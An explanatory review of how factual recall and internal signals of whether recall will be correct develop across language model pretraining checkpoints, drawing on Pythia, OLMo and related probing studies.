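# Factual self-knowledge and factual recall during language model pretraining

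## What are factual recall and factual self-knowledge, and how are they measured?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training on this task alone enables the model to supply many facts. For example, a large model will usually complete "The director of the movie Inception is" with "Christopher Nolan". With no database or document to consult, it has to produce the name from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Factual recall is the production of the correct attribute (Christopher Nolan) for a given subject (*Inception*) and relation (director) from the parameters alone.

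Models also complete such prompts wrongly, and the wrong answers look as fluent as the right ones. We can therefore use these prompts to test both whether the model produces the right name and whether anything inside the network, just before the name appears, indicates whether it will be right. Factual self-knowledge is information in the model about whether its recall of a fact is or will be correct. The term means that someone who could inspect the network's internal state could predict mistakes better than chance, and it implies nothing about consciousness.

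Factual recall and factual self-knowledge can both change during training. Recall might come first and self-knowledge develop from it, an internal signal of self-knowledge might form before the model recalls much, or the two might develop together. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need models they can inspect at many points in training, and clear definitions of recall, self-knowledge and what it means for one to track the other.

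### Models with a visible training history

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The model processes a large text corpus in batches, predicting each next token. After each batch, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Each adjustment is a training step. Most developers publish only the final parameters, if any, but a few also release checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at given steps. Each checkpoint can be run as a model, so a researcher can give the *Inception* prompt to the model as it was after 1,000 steps, after 50,000 steps and at the end of pretraining.

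The research group EleutherAI and its collaborators built the Pythia family of models for this kind of work. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the untrained network, ten early checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens and the whole run about 300 billion. Because the order is the same, the smallest and largest models have seen the same sentences about *Inception* by any given step, and researchers can look those sentences up with the published tools. After step 1,000, checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so two developments a few hundred steps apart would look simultaneous.

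The original suite has one run per model size on a given corpus, and a single run can be unrepresentative. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs from other random starting points, which brings five of the sizes to ten runs each.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a second open family. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, and tools to reconstruct the order of the training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) added models of up to 32 billion parameters and thousands of checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as Pythia. The developers then trained the models on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data, chosen partly to improve question answering on general knowledge. A study that covers both stages has to allow for the possibility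 that a jump in recall at the boundary comes from the new data.

### What counts as recalling a fact

Recall accuracy is the share of tested facts that a model recalls correctly. Researchers often take subjects, relations and attributes from a public database such as Wikidata, write a sentence template for each relation, and let the model finish the sentence. They use quite different rules for what counts as correct.

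In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) have the model pick the most probable token at each position and compare the resulting answer with the database. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sample many answers from the model's probabilities and record the fraction that are correct, so a model can recall a fact in, for example, three out of ten attempts.

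In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, the source of the *Inception* example, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) check where the tokens of the correct answer rank among the model's possible next tokens, without requiring the model to write the answer. A fact counts as "known" if more of these tokens are among the 500 most probable than among the least probable 30% of the vocabulary, and as "forgotten" if the reverse is true. This rule avoids the errors of string matching, but it counts "Christopher" towards "known" even if that token ranks 400th and the model will write some other name. The number of "known" facts can therefore rise without recall accuracy improving.

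A model can fail to recall a fact that is encoded in its parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has not encoded from facts that it has encoded but cannot retrieve when given only a question, such as "Where did the band Oasis play its first show?" Both count as failures in recall accuracy.

### Four measurements that share a name

"Self-knowledge" is a looser word than "recall". Researchers have used it, or something close to it, for at least four things. Two of them are patterns in the activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes a particular text. (The parameters, by contrast, stay the same from text to text.)

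| Term | Meaning | What it would look like for *Inception* |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness signal | A pattern in the activations, present before the answer, that predicts whether the answer will be correct | Activations after "The director of the movie Inception is" resemble those that precede other correct answers |
| Truth signal | A pattern in the activations that separates true from false statements the model has read | Activations differ between a finished sentence that names Nolan and one that names Spielberg |
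| Calibrated confidence | Agreement between stated or implied confidence and the actual rate of correct answers | The model gives its answer 80%, and 80% of all its answers at that level are right |
| Entity familiarity | Information about whether the model has met a name before | Activations at "Inception" differ from those at the title of a film that does not exist |

The correctness signal comes closest to the ordinary meaning of factual self-knowledge, because it concerns the answer the model itself is about to give. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) look for it at the last token of the question, before the model has generated anything. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that a signal available this early could be used to stop a model before it writes a false answer.

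A truth signal concerns a complete statement, whether or not the model wrote it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a linear separation, in which the activations for true and false statements fall on opposite sides of a plane. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) looks for such a separation using datasets of true and false statements. "True" has a restricted meaning here, since a network learns only from its training text. In their simplified setting, Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute of a subject as the one that occurs with it most often. A model could carry a truth signal for a fact it cannot recall, much as a person may recognize a name on a list but be unable to produce it unaided.

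Entity familiarity is a coarser measure than correctness on individual facts. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) labels an entity known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it gets all of them wrong. But a model may recall the director of *Inception* and miss its composer. The title is equally familiar in both cases, but a signal that tracks correctness would have to differ between them.

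Familiar associations can also produce false answers, as Cheang and colleagues illustrate with Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text. That association can lead a model to complete some statements about him correctly, but also to name Chicago as his birthplace, when he was born in Honolulu. An internal pattern that reflected only the strength of the association would look the same in both cases.

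Confidence can be the probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer, a percentage it writes out, or what Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), the probability it assigns to a proposed answer being correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states from what a classifier can read in its activations. Good calibration does not imply a correctness signal, meaning confidence that differs between right and wrong answers. For example, a model that answers 10% of questions correctly and gives every answer 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the same model gave 95% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one, its confidence would separate them perfectly, but its calibration would be terrible.

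### How a linear probe works

Researchers look for patterns in a model's activations by training linear probes, which are linear classifiers that test whether the activations carry a particular piece of information. The activations usually come from the residual stream. In a transformer such as Pythia or OLMo, this is a vector of numbers at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has 512 numbers in the smallest Pythia model and 5,120 in the largest. The model computes its next token from the vector's final state at the last position, so the vector at "is" in the *Inception* prompt is the natural place to look for information about the name that follows.

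To build a probe for the correctness signal, a researcher runs the model on some thousands of prompts and saves the vector at the last token of each, at one chosen layer. The researcher labels a prompt 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model itself does not change. The probe computes a score

f(x) = w · x + b

where x is the saved vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The product w · x multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds up the results. Tamoyan and colleagues turn the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))), and choose w and b so as to minimise the sum of

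−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

over the training prompts, where y is the label. Under this formula a confident wrong prediction costs a great deal and a confident right one almost nothing.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compute w more simply, as the average of the vectors that precede right answers minus the average of those that precede wrong answers. A prompt's score is its vector's position along the line from the "wrong" average to the "right" one.

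A probe with 5,120 weights can separate almost any 5,000 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, so researchers test the probe on prompts that weren't used to fit it. Tamoyan and colleagues hold back 30% of their data for this. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues choose the layer on one set of 10,000 trivia questions and fit the direction on others. They then test the direction on further trivia and on separate subjects, such as which country a city is in, to see whether it reflects more than the quirks of one dataset.

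A probe's success on new prompts shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, or even that the information is about the model. If a model gets nearly every question about a city's country right and nearly every question about a birth year wrong, a probe that detects only the relation would predict the model's success very well. Kadavath and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, and they acknowledge that it might be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

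One check is to see how much an outsider could predict from the question alone. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do this by training predictors on a different model's numerical summaries of the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that reason before they answer, uses a stricter check. It compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for both. This doesn't work when a model recalls a name immediately, because its activations before the answer are identical every time it gets the same prompt. Instead, one can compare checkpoints, since the *Inception* prompt is the same at step 20,000 and step 100,000 and only the model has changed.

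### Why 90% accuracy can mean nothing

If an early checkpoint answers 10 of 100 prompts correctly, a probe that always predicts "wrong" will be 90% accurate without using the activations. A probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the more common class (here, 90%). Tamoyan and colleagues report the majority baseline as a "random baseline", a name that might suggest 50%.

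AUC (also written AUROC) does not reward a probe that always predicts "wrong". AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. With 10 right answers and 90 wrong ones, there are 900 pairs to compare. The probe gives every prompt the same score, so all 900 pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.5, which is chance.

Another probe might rank the right answer higher in 810 of the 900 pairs, for an AUC of 0.9. It could still give every prompt less than a 50% chance of success, which is sensible when only one in ten succeeds. With a cut-off at 50%, it too would predict "wrong" for all 100 prompts and score 90%. The two probes have the same accuracy, even though only the second separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Their AUCs differ because, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues point out, AUC does not depend on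 any particular cut-off. For the same reason, it does not measure calibration.

The majority baseline also changes during training. If a later checkpoint gets 50 of the 100 prompts right, the baseline falls to 50%. A probe with 80% accuracy is then 30 points above the baseline, even though raw accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%. Subtracting the baseline only partly corrects for this. A probe can beat the baseline by at most 10 points at the early checkpoint and 50 at the later one, so the gain may grow with recall even if the signal has not improved. AUC has the same range at both checkpoints, but the early estimate is rough because it relies on only ten right answers.

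### Three meanings of "tracks"

The claim that self-knowledge tracks recall could mean three different things, even if a study measures recall accuracy and the AUC of a correctness probe at every checkpoint of a model.

It could mean that the probe first beats chance at the same checkpoint where the model first recalls some of the facts. For a correctness signal, this is partly a matter of definition, because the probe's AUC requires both right and wrong answers and is undefined while the model gets every fact wrong. The signal therefore cannot be detected before the model recalls any facts, even if its components form earlier. Truth signals and entity familiarity can be, because researchers can label statements as true or false, and names as real or invented, without reference to what the model recalls.

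It could mean that factual recall and factual self-knowledge rise together. A model might go from recalling 5% of the facts to recalling 40% while its AUC for self-knowledge stays at 0.80. The two would then have started together, but only recall would have kept improving. Even if both improve in parallel, that is only weak evidence of a link, since training improves almost everything about a model over the same steps, including its grammar.

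Or it could mean that a gain in one predicts a gain in the other on the same facts. To test this, a researcher needs a record of every fact at every checkpoint. Say a model misses 900 of 1,000 facts at step 20,000 and recalls 200 of those 900 by step 60,000. The researcher can then check whether the probe's scores rose more for these 200 facts than for the 700 that the model still misses, and at which checkpoint. Any good probe's scores should rise when the answers become correct, because its labels come from recall. An earlier rise is more interesting because it would predict what the model is about to learn, although it counts as an error at that checkpoint, where the probe predicts success and the model still fails. If the scores rise only some checkpoints later, recall improved first. Averages over all the facts cannot distinguish these cases, because recall may improve on films while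 the probe improves on cities, and both averages will still rise.

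## How does factual recall develop during pretraining?

Recall accuracy generally rises during pretraining, but it is an average over facts that the model learns at different times and sometimes forgets. To compare recall with self-knowledge, researchers need to know when the model learned a given fact and what changed inside the model beforehand. This is hard to establish from real training text, because a fact may appear in thousands of documents in different wordings. Some researchers therefore train small models on invented facts, which lets them control how often each fact appears.

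### Three phases in a small model

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer on biographies of fictional people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Each biography has six sentences in random order, such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." The default dataset covers about 64,000 people. The model has 8 layers and 44 million parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. Training runs for 16,000 steps with 128 biographies per step.

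Every sentence gives the name and the type of attribute before the value, so predicting "Statistics" tests recall. The researchers can run this test at any checkpoint without first teaching the model to answer questions. They wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 of them in training and kept the other five for testing, so the model can't pass by repeating a sentence it has seen about that person.

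The main measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct value. A model that has learned nothing about individuals can still learn that the data contain 200 universities, all about equally common. It can then do no better than giving each one a probability of 1/200, for a loss of −ln(1/200), or about 5.3. The "no knowledge" baseline is the average of this best possible loss across the six attributes. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people.

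The loss goes through three phases. It first falls steeply for a very short time, while the model learns the general statistics of each attribute. It then stays at the baseline for a long time, during which the model gets almost nothing right. Finally, it drops below the baseline, and accuracy climbs as the model learns who studied what. Zucchet and colleagues saw this pattern at every learning rate, batch size and model size they tried (up to 400 million parameters), and even when they replaced attention with a recurrent network.

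The plateau lengthens almost in proportion to the number of people. At 128 biographies per step, a given person comes up about once every 500 steps in a population of 64,000 and once every 1,000 steps in a population of 128,000. One biography is not enough evidence to link James with Statistics, since his major could be a random draw from the list. The model needs several biographies of James before the pairing stands out. If the number it needs stays roughly constant, doubling the population doubles the number of steps required. Another possible explanation for the plateau is that the parameters are near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat and gives the optimiser little direction. Zucchet and colleagues think the near-linear growth supports the first, statistical explanation.

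### What changes while recall stays flat

To recall an attribute, the model has to move information between tokens. Transformers do this through attention, in which each position takes in a weighted mix of information from earlier positions. Previous interpretability research suggests that recall has three steps. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token, "Zhu". Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then act like a lookup table, adding what the model has stored about James to the residual stream at that position. A late attention layer picks out his major and carries it to the position where the model must predict it.

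This last step also matters for learning. When the model predicts the wrong major, training sends a correction back along the same attention links. If the model attends mainly to "holds a degree in", the correction goes mostly to those words and does little to connect James with Statistics.

Zucchet and colleagues used a method they call attention patching to test whether this accounts for the plateau. They trained a reference model and saved its checkpoints. They then trained a second model from the same starting parameters, but throughout training they replaced its attention weights with those a chosen reference checkpoint produced on the same text. The second model had no plateau when the checkpoint came from after the reference model's plateau. Among checkpoints from during the plateau, later ones made the second model learn faster.

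However, attention from steps 500 and 1,000 was worse than attention from an untrained network. This fits the explanation because the reference model at this stage attends to the words that indicate the attribute type, which is all it needs for the general statistics. Its attention to names then rises throughout the plateau.

The circuit for recall therefore forms while recall accuracy is still close to zero. A checkpoint that recalls nothing may already differ a great deal from an untrained model, and a probe for truth or familiarity might detect some of that difference. Zucchet and colleagues did not train such probes, so it remains an open question whether models contain information about truth or familiarity during the plateau.

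Once the circuit has formed, the model can use it for everyone in the data. This is why a few very common people can shorten the plateau. When the *i*-th person's frequency was proportional to i^(−α), the plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8 (0 would make everyone equally common). However, the model then learns rare people more slowly. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" each appeared eight times as often as any other person. By the end, the model confidently recalled the celebrities' attributes but got only about half of the other people's attributes right. Real text is uneven too, so the average recall of a real model combines facts at very different stages of learning.

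### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. The training data doesn't show where these people studied, so the best prediction follows the general statistics and gives every university a probability of 1/200. But once the model begins to learn about the people in its training data, it also begins to predict specific attributes for the unseen people with high confidence, and its loss on them rises above the baseline.

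Suppose the model is given a new name and assigns 60% probability to one university, dividing the remaining 40% equally among the other 199. The favourite is nearly always wrong, and when it is, the loss is about 6.2. A model that had learned nothing about any individual would assign equal probability to all 200 universities, for a lower loss of about 5.3. This overconfidence is evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge, at least in its behaviour. If the network does represent the name as new, that information does not stop it from strongly favouring one answer.

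The model is nevertheless less confident about people who weren't in its training data than about people who were. Its top choice has a lower probability on average, and it spreads the rest more widely. So although the model is badly calibrated on unfamiliar people, its probabilities give some basis for guessing whether a person was in the training data. It is unclear how accurate those guesses would be, since Zucchet and colleagues report average confidence but no AUC.

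The signal is closer to entity familiarity than to correctness, since it separates people who appeared in the training data from people who didn't, but doesn't separate right from wrong answers about the same person.

The paper describes the confident errors as emerging simultaneously with knowledge, and in an appendix as appearing "shortly after the plateau phase". The experiment was a single run with checkpoints every 125 steps at first and about every 500 steps after step 2,000, so it could easily miss a short lag between the two. The gap in confidence between familiar people and strangers was also unlikely to appear before the knowledge did, because a model that predicts from the same general statistics for everyone is equally confident about both groups. The model's activations might distinguish the groups earlier, but this experiment examined only its predictions.

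### How often does a fact have to appear?

In models trained on real text, recall of well-known facts rises early. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts, each in 12 languages. In English, the model recalled about 80% of the facts by step 50,000, after about 209 billion tokens, and improved little over the next 350,000 steps.

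Recall is much lower when most of the facts are obscure. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tested a fully trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo on PopQA, whose questions are mostly about obscure subjects. The model answered 10.4% of all the questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occur together. Its smaller size accounts for some of the difference from the 80% that Liu and colleagues found, but the choice of facts clearly matters a great deal. If a study of self-knowledge tests only famous facts, recall will look almost complete early in training, and later checkpoints will give few wrong answers for a correctness probe to detect.

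Liu and colleagues estimated how common each fact is by counting the training documents that contain both its subject and its answer. Across all the languages, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of recall was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000, but had reached 0.95 by step 30,000 and was 0.93 at step 400,000.

They also looked for the document count that best separates recalled facts from missed ones. For English it was 108, and predicting that the model would recall facts above that count, and miss the rest, was right 82% of the time. This is barely better than always predicting success, since the model recalled about 80% of the English facts. The correlation across languages is better evidence that frequency matters.

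It also means that a probe could predict fairly well whether an answer is correct by detecting only how common the subject is, just as it could by detecting only the relation. To find out whether the activations contain anything more specific, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers about equally common facts.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) reconstructed OLMo's training batches to count how often a fact had appeared in training by a given checkpoint, which a total count for the corpus does not show. They wanted to know when a relation becomes linear, meaning that a single linear transformation maps the model's vector for a subject to its vector for the answer, such as from Miles Davis to "trumpet". They tested the transformation by using it to edit the subject's vector and checking whether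 the model's answer changed as intended.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, such edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose subjects and answers had occurred together at least about 1,000 times. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the threshold was about 4,000. It made no difference whether the model reached that number early or late in training, so the number of exposures predicts this kind of structure better than the training step does. The structure correlates with recall accuracy but is not the same thing. The thresholds are also averages over whole relations, so they do not mean that a model needs 1,000 examples to learn one fact.

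Counts based on names also miss many mentions, such as when a document calls the Buffalo Bills "the team", and can include false ones, such as when "Buffalo" means the city. To address this, Gottesman and colleagues annotated the entities in English Wikipedia and trained their own models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters on it. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted recall better than the subject's Wikipedia page views, a common measure of popularity. Wording also seemed to matter. Among facts with more than 1,000 such passages, those the model recalled had a larger share of passages that named both entities outright.

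### Models also forget

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how a single exposure to a fact affects a model's recall of it. They resumed OLMo's pretraining from three checkpoints and inserted 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. The model saw some passages once and others ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. After each exposure, the log probability of the correct completions jumped and then declined. On this account, a model learns to recall a fact when these small gains build up faster than they fade.

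The fading is quick at first and then slows down. If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains *t* steps after its peak, then

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

where *a* is the rate of forgetting. For the 7-billion-parameter model, *a* was between 0.14 and 0.26. At 0.2, the model loses a fifth of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another fifth between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting tended to be slower when the model had seen paraphrases.

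Extending these lines to zero suggests that a gain would disappear after very roughly 100 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", meaning that gains from a fact that recurs less often than this would never accumulate, however long training lasted. They followed the model for only a few billion tokens after the last exposure, so the threshold is a large extrapolation. Their experiment shows how the probability of an answer changes, but not when the model begins to recall it, because they did not check the answers the model would generate.

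Later checkpoints gained about as much from each exposure as earlier ones. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that OLMo's later checkpoints were worse at learning invented facts and lost more of their existing abilities. They also found that, as pretraining goes on, the feed-forward layers rely on a narrower set of their stored vectors, which new facts may overwrite. When they boosted the inactive part of these layers in the final checkpoint, that checkpoint generally learned more and forgot less.

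The disagreement probably comes from differences in training data and settings. Kim and colleagues switched the model to biomedical abstracts, whereas Chang and colleagues kept OLMo's corpus and learning-rate schedule, which is closer to normal pretraining.

Changing the training data can quickly damage recall. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training on new people only, performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps. The attention patterns barely changed, which suggests the damage was in the feed-forward layers. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports a similar collapse after fine-tuning on unrelated facts, although the ability to verify the old facts declined more slowly.

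Factual recall may decline even while the loss falls. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, continued training three finished models on updated Wikipedia articles. The loss on the articles fell steadily, while recall rose and fell. OLMo's recall score peaked at 49% after two passes through the data and then declined, and all the models learned little about rare subjects. These were short runs on a narrow set of articles, so recall may be steadier in ordinary pretraining. Still, the result is a good reason to test recall at every checkpoint rather than infer it from the loss.

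Models also gain and lose facts within a single pretraining run. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 steps and found that it both learned and forgot common facts more often than rare ones. It forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times since the previous test, and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. Learning was fastest in the last 20,000 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues saw it level off early in a larger model with better-known facts. The timing also differed between relations. Gottesman and colleagues' model learned most about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000, and most about countries between 80,000 and 100,000.

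Some of these changes may come from lucky guesses, particularly for relations such as religion that have few likely answers. But they are probably not all noise, because facts that switched more often between right and wrong were also easier to override with a false statement in the prompt. This suggests that the model held them more weakly. Such facts would be especially useful for studying self-knowledge, because researchers could also check whether a correctness signal weakens before the model loses a fact.

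## When in training does a model begin to signal whether its recall will succeed?

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych looked for a correctness signal in checkpoints from throughout Pythia-1.4B's pretraining. They concluded that the signal "appears quite early in training and saturates quickly". Their study is the most direct evidence on when the signal forms for simple facts. However, they did not plot recall alongside the signal, and their curves only partly support their conclusion.

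### Players, films, cities and songs

The dataset has 14,648 facts from Wikidata about football players, films, cities and songs. Each category has four relations, such as a player's birthplace, a film's genre, a city's country or a song's artist. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence about one fact, and a linear probe reads the model's residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

Early prompts, such as "The player Youri Djorkaeff was born in the city of", ended differently for each relation. A probe at the last token could therefore simply identify the relation and learn which relations the model is good at. To prevent this, Tamoyan and colleagues put the relation first and ended every prompt with the same word, as in "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is". They also tried to balance known and forgotten facts across the relations within each category.

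The share of facts that count as known still differs between categories. For Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model that they also tested, it is about two thirds for films and cities, but only 31% for players and 43% for songs. A rule that predicts "known" for every film and city and "forgotten" for every player and song would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for always predicting the more common label. The probe was right 82% of the time on held-out facts, so it must detect more than the category. Much of its accuracy could still come from other general properties, such as how famous the subject is.

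### A loose definition of "known"

A fact counts as "known" if its answer's tokens fall in the model's top 500 predictions (the top 1% of Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens) more often than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. It counts as "forgotten" if the reverse is true. A model can therefore get a "known" fact wrong.

The rule leaves out facts whose answer is a single token ranked between 501 and about 35,000, counting them as neither known nor forgotten. This makes the probe's task easier, because it only has to distinguish answers near the top of the list from those near the bottom.

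The published counts do not quite fit this rule. They add up to the same total in every category for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-12B, although two models would be unlikely to leave out the same number of facts. The two models also have identical counts for films (3,602 known and 1,810 forgotten). The counts for Pythia-12B imply a majority baseline of 63%, while the paper's results give 67% to 69%. The film row for one of the models is probably a copying error.

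The loose definition matters most early in training. Zucchet and colleagues found that a model first learns the general statistics of each attribute and only later learns about individuals. Once a model has learned to answer prompts about a song's language with the name of a language, "English" is likely to be in its top 500 predictions for every song. Every song in English then counts as known, even if the model has learned nothing about any of them. A probe could do well on these labels by detecting which prompts have common answers.

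### The curve for Pythia-1.4B

Tamoyan and colleagues trained probes on checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, from step 0 to step 143,000. At step 0, the probes did no better than the majority baseline. After that, accuracy on the facts used to fit the probes rose quickly and soon levelled off, while accuracy on held-out facts rose more gradually.

The most accurate probes were on the middle layers for the training facts and on the upper layers for held-out facts. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) also locates a form of self-knowledge fairly late in the network. The researchers corrupted the subject of a question, then restored the model's activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought back its yes-or-no judgement about whether it knew the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the strongest effect came about two thirds of the way through the layers, whereas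 earlier work had located the facts themselves about a third of the way through. This suggests that the network retrieves a fact before it judges whether it knows it, but it need not have learned to do these things in that order.

The claim that the signal "saturates quickly" holds only for the facts used to train the probe. On held-out facts, which are a better test, the improvement was gradual. A probe on Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 weights and about 10,000 facts to fit, so it can pick up some accidental patterns in its training facts. The vectors at the word "is" may also be very similar across prompts in an untrained network. As they become more distinct, the probe can fit its training facts better, even if the vectors carry no more information about correctness.

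It is also hard to tell how large the improvement was. The paper gives AUCs for finished models but plots the checkpoint results as accuracy, and its text doesn't give the baseline or the accuracy at any checkpoint. Even in the finished 12-billion-parameter model, the probe beat the baseline by only 12 points on held-out facts, and the gain was smaller in smaller models. The probe's accuracy only matched the baseline at step 0, but this doesn't prove that there was no signal, since accuracy can miss a weak signal that AUC would detect.

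### Whose knowledge does the probe predict?

Tamoyan and colleagues do not say whether they relabelled the facts at every checkpoint, which affects how to interpret the curve. If they did, the labels at step 0 would come from an untrained network, which ranks tokens more or less arbitrarily. About 1% of the answer tokens should then fall in the top 500 and 30% in the bottom band, so about 97% of the labelled facts would count as forgotten. A probe that always predicted "forgotten" would be 97% accurate at that step, leaving almost no room for the rise the paper describes.

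The rise is easier to explain if the labels came from a single checkpoint, perhaps the final one. A probe at step 5,000 would then be predicting what the model will recall at the end of pretraining, rather than what it can recall at step 5,000. The probe might do this by detecting how common the subject is. That would show that learning is predictable to some degree, but not that the model had self-knowledge at step 5,000.

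### Does the signal survive changes in wording?

Tamoyan and colleagues tested this on the fully trained Gemma 2 2B. They fitted the probe on the normal prompts and then changed the prompts in the test set. Accuracy fell slightly, from 82.0% to about 80% when they put the subject in quotation marks and to 79.1% when they added an irrelevant sentence about a cat and a thunderstorm.

Other changes to the prompt lowered accuracy more. Accuracy was 75.6% when the prompt began with the same request in question form ("Who is the director of the movie Inception?"), 75.3% when it began with facts about other subjects, and 65.0% when it began with facts about the same subject, such as the release year of *Inception* before the request for its director.

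Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that the added facts dilute the signal. The added facts could also change which answers the model can recall, which would make the old labels wrong. Either way, the probe does not depend on one exact wording. These tests used a different model from the one used for the checkpoint curve, so the signal in an early Pythia checkpoint could be much more fragile.

### The first 10 billion tokens

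The first trained checkpoint in the curve is step 5,000, after about 10.5 billion tokens of training. Recall can be well under way by then. For example, Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, already recalls 43.5% of one set of facts at this step. If Pythia-1.4B began to recall facts and developed a correctness signal before step 5,000, the curve would not show which came first. EleutherAI published 14 trained checkpoints from before step 5,000, so researchers could repeat the experiment at finer intervals.

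The first public checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B comes after about 3 billion tokens. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) retrained the model from scratch and tested it every 200 steps up to that point on choosing the larger or smaller of two entities. It already found a heuristic based on how frequent the entities' names are. The tasks did not test recall of individual facts, but information about frequency would give a probe a crude basis for predicting whether recall will succeed.

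Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found an even larger early change in a different kind of self-knowledge. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its activations at one of them, without changing the text. They then asked the model to identify that sentence, and trained a linear probe to identify it from the activations at the last token.

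After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, but the model's answers were at chance (one in nine, or 11.1%). In the released base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe could therefore detect the information long before the model's answers reflected it. The size of the gap depended heavily on the layer where the researchers added the vector. When they added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time.

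Even on the untrained network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. Random weights can evidently carry information from one part of a text to another. Because a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to learning, it is useful to include an untrained network in any checkpoint study, as Tamoyan and colleagues did.

The result provides little evidence about the order in which recall and self-knowledge develop. Rubin and colleagues added the information to the network themselves, using a vector four times as long as a typical activation. A correctness signal instead depends on what the model has stored, and an untrained model has stored no facts.

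### Later checkpoints on exam questions

Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained correctness probes on a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. They wanted to monitor a model during training without waiting for it to generate answers. Their probes use only the prompt's activations to predict how often the model will succeed. The six benchmarks are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and tests of mathematics, code and reasoning. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question and, for the AUC, counted the question as a success if at least half the answers were right.

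Their best probe is a small transformer that reads the activations at every layer. When they trained and tested it on the same checkpoint, its AUC was nearly flat on average and rose slightly on MMLU:

| Training step | Average AUC on six benchmarks | AUC on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.661 |
| 400,000 | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| 600,000 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| 800,000 | 0.789 | 0.674 |
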